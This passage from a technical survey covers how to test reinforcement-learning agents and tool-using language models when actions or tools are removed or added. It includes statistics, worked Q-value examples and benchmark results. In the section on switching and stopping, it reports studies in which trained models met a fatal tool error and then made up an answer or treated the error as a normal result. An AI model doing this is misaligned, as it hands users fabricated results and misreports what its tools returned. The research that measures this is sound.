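The search is also hard to apply to action sets, because there is no halfway point between having the jump action and not having it. Biagiola and Tonella leave such settings to future work. To save time, their search assumes that an agent that fails on one combination will also fail on any harder one. This assumption would be risky for action sets, because removing a second action can make learning easier by leaving the agent fewer actions to try, even though it can't raise the best possible return.

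### Seeds, intervals and averages

The tester has to train more agents to account for variation between seeds, because playing more episodes with one trained agent doesn't remove it. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and examined what smaller experiments would have found. Most published results on these games came from 3 or 5 runs. For one pair of algorithms, the larger sample suggested that the published ranking was backwards.

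They recommend reporting a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. To get one by bootstrapping, a program repeatedly draws a new sample from the observed runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. With several games, the program draws separately within each game. For an adaptation score, it should also redraw the reference and random runs, because their returns are uncertain too.

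Agarwal and colleagues got good confidence intervals with ten runs per game, but with three the intervals were too narrow. They pooled 26 games, and a single task can need more runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example using DQN on a small navigation task, where accurate bootstrap intervals took about 20 runs and an accurate average about 30. Three seeds per removal therefore seems too few. The earlier estimate of 720 GPU-hours for Procgen assumed three, and with ten the reference agents alone would take 2,400 GPU-hours.

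To summarize many games in one number, Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the run scores and averages the rest. In an invented example, eight adaptation scores are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 5.0. The 5.0 comes from a game whose reference agent barely beat random play. The ordinary mean is 1.05, which suggests adaptation better than the reference, although seven of the eight scores are below 1. The interquartile mean is 0.55.

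In adaptation tests, dropping the lowest quarter of scores can hide serious failures. An agent that copes with most removals but collapses completely after a few could still get a respectable interquartile mean, and those collapses may be what the tester most wants to know about. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs above each possible score, which would show the collapses.

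### What a human baseline adds

Atari researchers commonly scale scores so that a random agent gets 0 and an average human player gets 1. Human players are also a useful comparison after an action is removed. A person who practised with jump and then lost it has old habits to overcome, much like the tested agent, whereas the reference agent never had the action. A tester can compare how far the person's and the tested agent's scores fall and how quickly they recover. Researchers have made comparisons of this sort with altered Atari games.

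People bring knowledge from outside the game, such as what a ladder is for, so a gap between people and agents doesn't necessarily reflect what each learned from playing. The human scores used for comparison also have to come from the changed game. If removing the jump action halves what people can score, an agent measured against their old average will look worse than it is.

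## Removing actions at test time

A removal test measures how well a trained agent plays after it loses one or more of its actions. Blocking the action is easy. Most of the work goes into making sure that a low score reflects a failure to adapt. A typical test has five steps:

1. Train the agent with the full action set, using several seeds. Record its return and how often it uses each action.
2. Choose what to remove, preferring actions that the agent uses often.
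3. Check which levels a player can still win without the action.
4. Train reference agents that never have the action.
5. Remove the action and run the tested, reference and random agents on the same levels. Report the adaptation score along with the share of levels won and how the agent lost the others, for example by falling into a pit or running out of time.

It can be hard to check that a level is still winnable. In a small game, a program can search every reachable position. In a larger one, a win by the reference agent or a human shows that the level is winnable, but a loss may only mean that the player wasn't good enough. Testers can avoid the problem by designing levels with a known second route. Some benchmarks for language models that use software tools take this approach. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), for instance, has a "block mode" that disrupts some of the useful ways to complete a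 task but always leaves the task solvable.

Levels that are impossible to win without the removed action are still useful for testing whether the agent collects the coins it can reach and stays out of the pit.

### Three ways to take an action away

With masking, the agent chooses only from the remaining actions, so every action it chooses works. With replacement, the agent can still choose the removed action, but the game treats it as "do nothing". In an unannounced failure, the action works at the start of the episode and stops working partway through, without any signal.

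Suppose that on the ground before a pit a trained policy gives jump a probability of 0.6, right 0.3 and left 0.1. Masking divides each remaining probability by their sum, 0.4:

right: 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75

left: 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

With replacement, the probabilities stay as they were and the agent stands idle 60% of the time. Its average progress to the right is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 squares per step, compared with 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 under masking. Both agents go right three times as often as left, so if nothing else in the game moves, they follow the same kinds of path, but the agent with replacement is 2.5 times slower. If there are enemies or a time limit, the idle steps can make the agent lose.

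Replacement hurts an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value much more than one that samples from its action probabilities. If jump has the highest value and pressing it changes nothing on the screen, the first agent will press it at every step until time runs out. The second takes 2.5 steps on average to pick a different action. The two agents may know the game equally well, so comparing them under replacement partly measures how they pick actions.

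An unannounced failure can happen when the agent is in a place it would never have entered without the action, such as a platform with gaps on both sides. An agent without memory or further training will then behave just as it does under replacement, but an agent that remembers its last few moves could notice that jump has stopped working. Under masking, the agent doesn't have to work this out. It therefore makes sense to test agents with memory under both masking and unannounced failure, since the difference between the scores indicates how much the agent loses by not noticing.

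The reference agent must lose the action in the same way as the tested agent, because a change in masking can itself lower the return. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game and masked most of the invalid choices of which unit to command. The agents reached an average return of 40 on every map size, but when the researchers removed the mask for evaluation, the return fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. On the largest map, the agents then made about 150 invalid selections per episode of at most 200 steps.

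The network produces a raw score for each action, which the softmax function turns into a probability. Masking replaces the forbidden action's score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, so its probability becomes practically zero. As Huang and Ontañón show, training then makes no direct adjustment to the original score. The agent never learns to avoid the action because it never gets to choose it. A reference agent trained with jump masked might therefore keep pressing jump in a test that uses replacement, and its low return would make the tested agent look good by comparison.

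### Why masking is not adaptation

Masking guarantees that the agent's next move is legal, but it doesn't change the agent's learned Q-values. These estimate the return from following its usual policy after that move, which may include a jump ten steps later even if jumping has been removed.

For example, a level of the platform game might start at a fork and have no coins. If the agent goes right, it can reach the flag in 5 steps, but it has to jump a gap that starts 3 steps from the fork. If it goes left, it drops onto a lower path, too far down to climb back, and reaches the flag by a ramp in 15 steps. The flag is worth 10 points and the discount factor is 0.95, so the value of being n steps from the flag is 10 × 0.95ⁿ. The table gives the Q-values of an agent that has learned this level perfectly and the correct values after jump is removed.

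| Position | Action | Learned Q-value | Correct value without jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | Right, towards the gap | 7.74 | 4.18 |
| Fork | Left, towards the ramp | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| One step before the edge | Right | 8.57 | 3.77 |
| One step before the edge | Left | 7.74 | 4.18 |
| Edge of the gap | Jump | 9.03 | Not available |
| Edge of the gap | Left | 8.15 | 3.97 |
| Edge of the gap | Right, into the gap | 0 | 0 |

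At the fork, the masked agent compares 7.74 with 4.63 and goes right. The mask doesn't affect this choice, because the agent wouldn't have jumped at the fork anyway. At the edge, jump is unavailable, and the highest remaining value is 8.15, for stepping back. That value is high only because the learned policy would return immediately to the edge and jump. One step from the edge, the agent compares 8.57 with 7.74 and returns to the edge. It moves back and forth between these two squares until the episode ends with a return of 0.

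The reference agent takes the ramp and gets the flag. The tested agent had the right value for the ramp but never took it because its value for the other route was out of date. If training resumed, the values near the gap would fall a little with each trip back and forth. The lower values would spread back to the fork, and the agent would start going left. An agent that can simulate the game could make the same correction by recalculating its plans without the jump action. Either would count as adaptation, but masking the action alone would not, because it leaves every old value in place.

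### Choosing what to remove

Testers can sort actions by how well the reference agent does without them. If it does as well as an agent that has the action, the action is redundant. If it still wins but takes longer or scores less, the action is useful but replaceable. If it cannot win at all, and the tester has ruled out poor training, the action is essential. Replaceable actions make the best tests because the tested agent has another strategy to find. Redundant actions serve as a control. If the tested agent's return collapses when it loses an action it didn't need, it was relying on that action out of habit.

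Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide examples of each kind. In some of their Doom scenarios, a player needs only to move forward, turn left and, if there are enemies, attack. Turning right is useful but replaceable, since a player can face right by turning left most of the way round. In six Atari games, they compared agents that had all 18 actions with agents that had only the necessary ones, and found no clear overall difference. In the racing game Enduro, the agents with all 18 did better, although the extra actions had no new effects. Each agent had a fixed set of actions from the start of training, so the results help a tester predict how reference agents will do, but are of little use for predicting how an agent will do when it loses an action it has learned to use.

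An action's category also depends on the level and even on the position. Jump is redundant on flat ground, replaceable on a climb with a ramp and essential on a climb without one. *When Actions Disappear* illustrates the effect with a game on a 5×5 grid, in which the prey has to reach a goal while a predator tries to intercept it. With all five actions, the prey's average reward was 0.70. With "up" permanently removed it was 0.71, because the prey found other routes. The reward fell to 0.04 when each action disappeared at random with a probability of 0.3, and to −0.58 when an adversary chose which action to remove in each position. In a second grid game, where two players compete for resources, permanently removing "up" even raised the affected player's reward by 0.32.

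These agents kept training after the removals began, so the experiment tested fine-tuning. A frozen agent might have done much worse without "up". The comparison still shows that a tester who removed only "up" could have concluded that the agents were very robust.

The paper also explains which removals do the most harm. To a first approximation, the loss from forcing the agent's hand in one position is

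loss = chance of reaching the position × (Q-value of the best action − Q-value of the forced action)

An agent that loses 2 points each time it reaches a position, and reaches it in half of its games, loses an average of 1 point per game there. If it loses 10 points at another position but reaches it in only 5% of games, it loses an average of half a point per game there. In Leduc poker, the adversary removed actions in about 65 positions and lowered the average result to −2.32 per hand. Removing actions at random in the same number of positions gave an average of −1.03, so the choice of positions accounts for the difference.

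A tester could use this formula to find an agent's weak points and target them, which is better than using a fixed list of removals for finding out how badly that agent can fail. But agents with different weak points would then face different tests, and their scores would not be comparable, so a fixed, published list is better for ranking agents.

Removing actions one at a time can miss an agent's dependence on an action concept that has several labels. In Phoenix, for instance, a tester has to remove all three leftward moves together. But testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Procgen's 15 actions give 15 single removals, 105 pairs and 455 triples, and each needs its own reference agents. It seems more sensible to group the labels by what they do in each game and remove whole groups. A tester can also restrict an action without removing it, as one variant of the Atari game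 River Raid does with firing.

### Actions that are available at random

Researchers have an established theory of agents whose available actions change. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) extends the MDP so that the set of available actions is random each time the agent enters a state. Its examples include online advertising, where an ad becomes unavailable when its budget runs out.

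They illustrate the problem with two states. In the first, the agent can stay or go to the second state, and either choice earns a reward of ½. In the second, "up" earns 1 and "down" earns 0, and both lead back to the first state. "Down" is always available, but "up" is available only with probability p. An agent that learned its Q-values with every action available always goes to the second state, because those values assume it can use "up" there. Its average reward per step is (½ + p)/2, while an agent that stays in the first state earns ½, so going is worse whenever p is below ½. At p = 0, which amounts to permanent removal, the agent that goes earns ¼ per step, half of what it could have earned by staying. This is the same mistake as in the two-route example.

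One way to solve such problems is to treat the list of available actions as part of the state. The result is an ordinary MDP, but with up to 2ᵐ times as many states for m actions, or up to 262,144 times as many for the 18 Atari actions. Boutilier and colleagues prove that this expansion is unnecessary. An action's consequences don't depend on which other actions were available, so each action needs only one Q-value per state. The best policy therefore ranks the actions in each state, and the agent takes the highest-ranked one available.

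They also prove that a standard method, Q-learning, finds the right values after a small change. Q-learning updates the value of an action using the reward plus the best value in the next state:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, b) ]

Here s′ is the next state, b stands for the actions in that state and α is the learning rate. The modified rule takes the maximum over only the actions available when the agent arrives in s′. If "up" is often missing, the updates often use the value of "down", and the value of going to s′ falls accordingly. The proof requires bounded rewards, a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, and enough experience of every action in every state. It also assumes that the agent stores a separate value for each state-action pair.

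The guarantee doesn't carry over to neural networks, which don't store values separately. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the modified method fails. Two states share one weight for the action "right", whose value is w in the first state and 2w in the second. There is no discounting and all rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose w starts at −5 and the agent moves right into the second state, where only "right" is available. The update pulls w towards 2w = −10. With a learning rate of 0.1, w goes to −5.5, then −6.05, and it falls without limit if training keeps repeating only this transition. Ordinary Q-learning, which ignores availability, settles on −4 here, which is also wrong.

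Chandak and colleagues therefore adapt policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly to raise the expected return. They prove that, under standard assumptions, training converges to a policy that no small adjustment can improve, though a better one may exist. They tested the methods on three tasks in which each action was available 80% of the time. In one, a simulated robot in a maze had 16 unreliable actuators, each pushing it in a different direction. Q-learning eventually did as well as the policy-gradient methods in the maze, although its results varied more between runs. In another task, recommending products from a stock of 100, Q-learning levelled off at a lower return than the policy-gradient methods.

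An agent trained this way may not be ready for a removal test, in which an action disappears without warning and never returns. The theory assumes that availability depends only on the current state and not on what happened before, so a missing action may return at the next step.

The two-route level shows what this assumption can do. Suppose jump is available at the edge 80% of the time during training, and the agent steps back and returns whenever it is missing. The value of being at the edge, V, then satisfies

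V = 0.8 × 9.03 + 0.2 × 0.95² × V

which gives V ≈ 8.81. Discounted over the 3 steps from the fork, this is 7.55, still far above the ramp's 4.63. The agent correctly learns to walk to the gap and try again if necessary. If a tester then removes jump for good, it will pace at the edge forever, just like the agent that always had jump in training. It would have learned to prefer the ramp only if jump had been available less than about 13% of the time.

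It could help to train the agent with an action removed for a whole episode at a time, and to give it a memory or tell it which actions it has. The agent could then learn that a missing action stays missing and plan around it, but the removal at test time would no longer be much of a surprise. Chandak and colleagues make the related point in their lifelong-learning paper that when availability is random, an agent may meet every action it will ever have within one long episode. A tester should therefore report whether the agent ever trained without the removed action. The tester could also train the agent with some actions missing and test it with others missing, to see whether it has learned to cope with losses in general.

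### Language-model agents that lose their tools

Large language models can act by calling tools, which are programs that look up an order, convert a currency or send an email. The list of tools is the model's action set. In 2026, several research groups published tests in which some of the tools stop working.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, add failures to existing tests, mostly of customer-service tasks. They assign each task to one of three regimes. In the first, the original path still works and the model may only need to retry. In the second, one tool is blocked for the whole task and the model has to switch to an equivalent one. In the third, no path is left and the model should stop and pass the case on. This design addresses a flaw in tests that use only random failures, where a model that blindly retries can look robust because the tool happened to recover.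 Each call to an unblocked tool still has a 40% chance of a random fault, such as a timeout or false data, with at most five faults per task.

The success rate fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of seven models and ten task groups, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The drops come from random faults as well as blocked tools, so they don't isolate the effect of losing a tool.

Chen and colleagues then tried two remedies on a small model, Qwen3-4B. One was a "memory", a passage added to the model's instructions that lists which tools can replace each other, how often tasks succeeded after each kind of failure, and rules for retrying and switching. The other was reinforcement learning on tasks from all three regimes. The table gives the model's success rates with the original set of tools on 402 retail tasks it hadn't trained on.

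| Version of the model | No failures | With failures | Gain under failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 20.1% | – |
| With memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 16.8 points |
| After reinforcement learning, no memory | 64.5% | 26.4% | 6.3 points |
| Both | 63.9% | 40.8% | 20.7 points |

The memory contributed more, but it also gave the model outside help. It showed the model which substitutes existed, and the researchers updated its statistics after every test task based on whether the model had succeeded. With the statistics frozen, the gain on a larger set of tasks was 14.6 points instead of 18.4. The reinforcement-learning result comes from a single training run. The third regime appeared only in training, because the existing tests give no credit for stopping when a task is impossible.

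*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates temporary from permanent failures. The researchers built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and ran each task in five versions, one without failures and one for each of four kinds of failure, making 2,000 cases. A failure is either explicit, with an error message, or implicit, with a plausible but wrong answer, and it either affects one call or lasts. Before testing, a program lists every valid way to complete each task, so the researchers can count how many calls an agent wastes compared with the shortest recovery. This comparison partly replaces a reference agent.

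An explicit, permanent failure is the closest match to a removed action. The nine models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, recovered from an average of 38% of these failures, even though their instructions warned that tools might fail, compared with 81% of explicit failures that went away on a retry. Giving up sensibly counted as recovery in the quarter of tasks that had no alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when no tool failed, but only 27% when a tool failed permanently and 39.5% when it was also warned. Among the six models with downloadable weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in ordinary success but only 5 in recovery. Six models from different developers are too few to establish a trend, but the gap suggests that a high score on undisturbed tasks is a poor guide to recovery.

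If a tester blocks one of two equivalent tools in advance, the model may choose the other and never encounter the block. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by waiting until the model picks a tool from the group and then making that one fail, leaving the others intact. Game tests have the same problem, and in a game with two routes, a tester could likewise wait to see which one the agent takes and then remove the action it needs there.

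### Switching and stopping

In one experiment in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent does when its task has become impossible. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 6,050 examples in which it looked up places and did calculations with a fixed set of tools. One version learned by imitating worked examples, another by reinforcement learning. On some test tasks, a necessary tool returned a fatal error and no other tool could do its job.

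Before this training, the model correctly declined 12.2% of the impossible tasks. After 800 steps of imitation, it declined 0.2% and typically answered as if the error were a normal result. The version trained by reinforcement learning usually recognized the error, remarking for example that the tool seemed to be unavailable, but then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues suggest this happened because every training task was solvable and the reward never favoured stopping. A game agent trained only on winnable levels could have the same problem.

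Adding disturbed examples to the imitation data raised the figure to 99.6%. The model still solved most tasks in which a message marked a tool as obsolete and named a replacement, so it did not reach that score by declining everything. Its accuracy on those tasks was 5.3 points lower than on undisturbed tasks, while the gap for the version trained without disturbed examples was 45.3 points.

The researchers also trained the model on each type of disturbed example separately. When trained only to recover from unexpected messages, it handled replaced tools well, scoring 3.2 points below normal, but declined only 1.7% of impossible tasks. When trained only on fatal errors, it declined 99.2% of impossible tasks but scored 36.5 points below normal when it had to switch tools. Finding an alternative and recognizing that none exists appear to be separate skills, at least in this model. This is a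 good reason for a removal test to include levels with a second route and levels without one, and to score them separately.

### How far a failed tool resembles a missing action

In both cases the agent has to give up a plan and find another with what it has left. The two-route example corresponds directly to a model that keeps calling a blocked tool when an equivalent one is available. But several differences limit what we can learn about game-playing agents from tool studies.

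A broken tool usually returns an error message that a language model can read, but a removed game action returns nothing unless the tester adds a mask or a signal. Tools also tend to recover, so retrying them is often right, whereas every retry of a removed game action is wasted. *AnyAct*, a system by Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) that selects tools for language models, lowers the rank of a tool that keeps failing but never drops it entirely, in case it starts working again.

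The effect of a wasted attempt also differs. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a call to a blocked tool changes nothing, and the customer's order stays the same while the model generates its next response. In many games, enemies keep moving while the agent presses a button that no longer works.

Language models also have more ways to replace a removed action. They can read descriptions of the other tools and pick a likely substitute, while a standard game-playing network has only numbered outputs. Xu and colleagues always keep mouse, keyboard and command-line actions available, and a model can in principle use these to do almost anything the specialized tools do, only more slowly. The platform agent has no general-purpose action that could replace jump.

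Finally, most of these models never trained on the tools in the test, so they had no habit of using them, whereas a game agent may have pressed jump millions of times. The model closest to such an agent is the 7-billion-parameter one that trained on a fixed set of tools. Further training on undisturbed examples made it less likely to decline an impossible task than it was at the start.

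## Adding actions during training

In an addition test, training continues after the change, because an agent can rarely use a new action without learning about it first:

1. Train agents on a small action set, using several seeds, until their returns level off.
2. Add the new action at a set time and continue training for a stated number of steps.
3. Continue training a copy of each agent without the new action, to see how much it would have improved anyway.
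4. Train reference agents that have the full action set from the start.
5. Compare the returns, and record how often and where the agents use the new action.

The new action has to raise the highest return an agent can attain, as double jump does in the platform game, because otherwise an agent can ignore the action and still do as well as possible.

### Why an agent may ignore a useful action

The new output starts with untrained weights. Suppose that below a ledge a policy network gives left, right and jump raw scores of 1, 2 and 5, and the new double-jump output gives 0. After the softmax function, double jump has a probability of 0.6%. The problem is worse for an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value. If its old actions have values around 8 and the new one has a value near 0, it will choose the new one only through random exploration.

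In *Incremental Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Adaptive ϵ-Greedy Exploration*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2023) start new actions with values no higher than those of the existing ones. A high starting value would make the agent try a new action at once, but it could also damage what the agent already knows, because Q-learning would spread the inflated value to the old actions.

Agents are usually exploring much less by the time the new action is added. Many take a random action with probability ε, which starts near 1 and shrinks during training. If ε has fallen to 0.01 and there are four actions, the agent tries double jump at random on 0.25% of steps. If it is below a ledge on only one step in 100, it makes a useful double jump about once in 40,000 steps. Even then, it may walk off the ledge without touching the coins.

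The old policy also gets high returns, which keeps the agent away from places where the new action would help. An agent that has learned to run along the ground to the flag may rarely stop below a ledge. Its early double jumps will often be badly timed and lower its return, so it may learn to avoid the action before finding a good use for it.

Ding and colleagues measured the effect of adding actions during training on 14 Atari games. Their agents started with six actions, which were doing nothing, firing, and moving in four directions. The other 12 actions combined these, such as firing while moving left, and became available in three random groups, one after every 50 million frames. Training ended at 200 million frames. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, the Rainbow algorithm finished with a mean score of 3.23, compared with 5.02 when it had all 18 actions from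 the start.

That is a drop of 36%, but the median across games fell by only 14%, so a few games account for much of it. Lack of practice probably explains some of the drop too, since the agent had the last group of actions for 50 million frames and the comparison agent had them for 200 million. The games also differed in how much there was to gain from the added actions. In Boxing, the first six actions were enough to learn to play. In Defender, the agent that got its actions late barely improved when it got more.

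### Measuring uptake

Uptake is the share of the available improvement that the agent achieves within its adaptation budget:

uptake = (return after the budget − return before) / (reference return − return before)

Suppose the platform agent has a return of 8 before it can double jump and 11 after the extra training, and the reference agent has a return of 12. The platform agent's uptake is (11 − 8) / (12 − 8) = 0.75.

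The adaptation score is less suitable here because it counts skills the agent already had. The agent that ignored double jump in the earlier example had an adaptation score of 0.69 but an uptake of 0.

If a copy that continues training without double jump improves from 8 to 9, 9 is the better baseline. Uptake then falls to (11 − 9) / (12 − 9) = 0.67. Uptake can be negative if the agent uses the new action badly and its return drops. Like the adaptation score, uptake is unstable when the denominator is close to zero.

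A tester should also check that the agent's gain comes from the new action, for example by masking the action after training and measuring how far the return falls. If the return stays at 11, the agent improved in some other way. A large fall shows that the agent relies on the action, but the fall can be larger than the action's contribution, because an agent without the action may get stuck following a plan that no longer works.

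### Reference agents that learn badly

Extra actions can't lower the best possible return, but they can make learning harder. When they do, an agent that had every action from the start is a poor reference.

In *Growing Action Spaces*, Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues (2019) exploit this by adding actions as a curriculum. Two of their tasks are Mountain Car and Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-part pendulum upwards. The agent starts with only a full-strength push in either direction. Twice during training, each push splits into the original and one half as strong. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 1 for failing to reach it in 500 steps, and loses a small amount for each push.

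Agents that had the finest set of pushes from the start almost never found the goal and learned to save force instead. Agents whose action set grew found the goal early with strong pushes, then switched to gentler ones that incurred smaller penalties. Using the unsuccessful agents as the reference would give absurd results. An agent that learned to use the new actions well and improved from 0.5 to 0.7 would have an uptake of 0.2 / (−1 − 0.5) = −0.13 if the reference return were −1.

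They found a similar pattern in battles from the strategy game StarCraft, with 50 to 100 units on each side. At first all the agent's units formed one group and obeyed the same order, and later the group split into two and then four. Agents that commanded four groups from the start struggled, especially when outnumbered, while those that always had one group learned quickly but levelled off at a low win rate. The agents whose action set grew did better than both. Splitting further into eight groups made the final result slightly worse. A tester could allow for such effects by training reference agents in more than one way and using the best return, which would make an uptake above 1 less common.

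The StarCraft experiments also provide evidence about starting values. The agent estimated each new action's value as the value of a "parent" among the old actions plus a small learned correction. Removing this link hurt performance more than any other variation that Farquhar and colleagues tried. In the platform game, double jump could start with the value of jump, so the agent would try it in roughly the right places. However, the designer has to know which old action is the parent, and a test should count that knowledge as part of the adaptation budget.

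### Learning what actions do

In 2019, Chandak and colleagues proposed LAICA, a method that learns how new actions relate to old ones. It splits the policy into a decision network and an action map. The decision network takes the state and outputs a point in a continuous space, which represents the effect the agent should produce. The action map then selects an available action with that effect. When the action set grows, only the action map needs new weights.

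After each addition, the agent takes random actions for a while (500 episodes in one experiment) and stores the state before and after each one. An extra network converts each pair of states into a point, and the map predicts from that point which action the agent took. Training improves the predictions, and actions with similar effects tend to end up close together. This stage uses no rewards, so it is ordinary supervised learning and generally needs much less data than reinforcement learning. The method then holds the map fixed and trains the decision network on rewards as usual. This order is meant to reduce the dip in return that often follows an addition, when the agent uses new actions at the wrong moments.

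The approach assumes that actions close together in the space have similar effects. Under that assumption, Chandak and colleagues prove a limit on how much an agent loses by not having every possible action:

loss ≤ γ × ρ × ε × R_max / (1 − γ)²

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, ρ measures how quickly effects change with distance, and ε (not the exploration rate) measures how far a possible action can be from the nearest available one. As new actions fill the space, ε shrinks and later additions can improve the return by less. But the limit is numerically very loose. With γ = 0.99 it equals 9,900 × ρε × R_max, while two returns can't differ by more than 200 × R_max, so the limit is informative only when ρε is below about 0.02.

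The researchers tested LAICA on a maze and two recommendation tasks. The maze agent had eight thrusters that it could switch on or off in any combination, making 256 actions. In the other tasks, the agent chose from 1,498 video tutorials or 1,843 software tools to recommend to simulated users modelled on real click records. In each task, the researchers split the actions at random into five equal sets, gave the agent one set at the start and added the others at regular intervals. They compared LAICA with an agent that restarted from scratch after every addition and one that kept its policy and gained new outputs.

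Averaged over ten runs, the better of two versions of LAICA performed almost twice as well as both alternatives on all three tasks. The agent with new outputs preserved its old policy but made little use of the new actions. These are good results for large action sets, but LAICA was already ahead before the first addition, because learning the effects of actions also helps with a fixed set. The difference in return therefore overstates how much better LAICA is at learning to use new actions.

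The random split also helped because each new set contained actions much like the old ones. Chandak and colleagues don't expect the method to work when new actions are unrelated to anything the agent has used. Double jump would be a fairly easy case because it resembles jump, but a key that opens doors would be much harder.

### Restarting exploration

A simpler remedy is to make the agent explore again. Ding and colleagues propose adding two networks to an ordinary agent. One sets the exploration rate for each state and raises it where the agent's Q-values are still inaccurate. The other estimates how often the agent has taken each action in similar states, so that when the agent explores, it takes the least-tried action instead of a random one. A new action starts with an estimated frequency near zero, so the agent tries it first.

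With this method, Rainbow's final mean on the 14 Atari games rose from 3.23 to 6.11. Ordinary Rainbow with all 18 actions from the start scored 5.02. This doesn't prove an uptake above 1, because the ordinary agent lacked the new exploration method, which might have raised its score too. In a separate puzzle whose states and actions grew together over ten stages, the method needed 74% fewer training steps than random exploration. An agent that chose actions by their Q-values barely got past the sixth stage, as expected if new actions start with low values.

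MORPHIN, the 2026 system by de la Rosa and colleagues, restarts exploration in every state at once. It keeps its Q-values in a table and monitors the total reward of each episode. The Page-Hinkley test adds up the differences between these totals and their running average, and signals a change when the sum passes a threshold. The exploration rate then returns to 1 and declines again, while the table keeps its old values. When a new action becomes available, MORPHIN adds a row of zeros for it to the table and restarts exploration in the same way.

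The system also learns faster when its predictions are wrong. If "error" is the gap between the predicted and observed value of an action, the learning rate is

α* = α + (α_max − α) / (1 + e^(k − |error|))

where α is the normal rate, α_max the highest allowed and k a setting, for example 5. With k = 5, an error of 0 leaves the rate almost at α, an error of 5 puts it halfway to α_max, and an error of 10 takes it nearly all the way.

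In the moving-goal experiment behind the 1.7-fold gain mentioned earlier, MORPHIN took an average of 23,292 steps over 1,500 episodes, while an ordinary Q-learning agent took 40,684. After the goal first moved, MORPHIN needed about 136 episodes to settle on a good route and the ordinary agent needed 256. After later goal moves, the ordinary agent failed to settle within the 300 episodes available.

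The test with the added jump action produced only Q-value maps, so uptake of the action can't be calculated. The ordinary agent was also a weak baseline, because its exploration had been declining for 300 episodes and never restarted. A comparison with an ordinary agent that also restarted exploration when jump was added would show whether the rest of the system adds anything.

It is also doubtful that monitoring rewards could detect a new action. Adding jump changes no rewards until the agent uses it, so the program presumably has to treat the addition itself as the signal. In a traffic-light experiment, MORPHIN detected heavier traffic and added more aggressive signal phases to the action set, but it missed a later change to lighter traffic because the new rewards lay within the range of earlier ones. A useful new action is likewise a change for the better, so a detector that mainly responds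 to unusual rewards could easily miss it.

### A benchmark that adds and removes actions

The benchmark by Pan and colleagues uses the same tasks to test adding and removing actions. The tasks are an empty room in MiniGrid; the Procgen game BigFish, in which a fish grows by eating smaller ones; and the Atari game Atlantis, in which the player defends a city with three cannons. Each task has three action sets.

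| Environment | Smallest set | Middle set adds | Largest set adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | Turn left, turn right, forward | Step left, step right | Two diagonal steps forward |
| BigFish | Stay, up, down | Left, right | Four diagonal moves |
| Atlantis | Do nothing, fire | Fire right | Fire left |

An agent trains on the three action sets in order of increasing or decreasing size. It trains on each set for 3 million steps in MiniGrid and Atlantis and 5 million in BigFish. The researchers used ten seeds for MiniGrid and five for the games. During training, they regularly tested each agent on all three sets, including those it had not trained on yet. They report forgetting and forward transfer, as defined earlier, and the final return, averaged over all three sets at the end of training.

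Their own method, AACL (Action-Adaptive Continual Learning), builds on the same idea as LAICA. Before training on each action set, the agent takes 10,000 exploratory steps, which are random in MiniGrid. An encoder turns the states before and after each action into a list of 256 numbers, and a decoder predicts the action from the list. The policy then learns to output such lists, which the decoder translates into actions. If the action set grows, the decoder gets new outputs, and if it shrinks, the method masks the outputs for the missing actions. Unlike LAICA, AACL is also designed to prevent forgetting. When it retrains the decoder, it adds a penalty for changing weights that were important for earlier action sets.

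The comparison methods include fine-tuning, in which one agent continues training, and an agent that learns each action set independently. EWC and online EWC penalize changes to important weights throughout the network. CLEAR replays stored experience from earlier tasks, and Mask learns which parts of the network to use for each task. All of these methods had outputs for the largest action set from the start, which requires knowing in advance how many actions there will be. Another agent always had access to all the action sets, and the researchers treat its return as an upper limit. The table gives final returns.

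| Test | AACL | Fine-tuning | Best other method | All sets available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, added | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 (online EWC) | 0.94 |
| MiniGrid, removed | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.70 (Mask) | 0.94 |
| BigFish, added | 18.27 | 15.13 | 17.68 (CLEAR) | 24.77 |
| BigFish, removed | 10.03 | 3.01 | 1.84 (online EWC) | 24.77 |
| Atlantis, added | 59,498 | 51,312 | 31,396 (independent) | 296,949 |
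| Atlantis, removed | 32,818 | 2,913 | 19,541 (independent) | 296,949 |

AACL has the highest final return in every row, and its lead is much larger when actions are removed. Some of the other leads are uncertain. In BigFish with added actions, AACL's return is 18.27 ± 1.22 and CLEAR's is 17.68 ± 4.79, so the ranking could easily be reversed. Pan and colleagues describe these margins as 95% confidence intervals, but in their appendix they label some of the same MiniGrid margins as standard errors. If the margins are standard errors, the 95% confidence intervals are more than twice as wide as reported.

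### Adaptation or memory?

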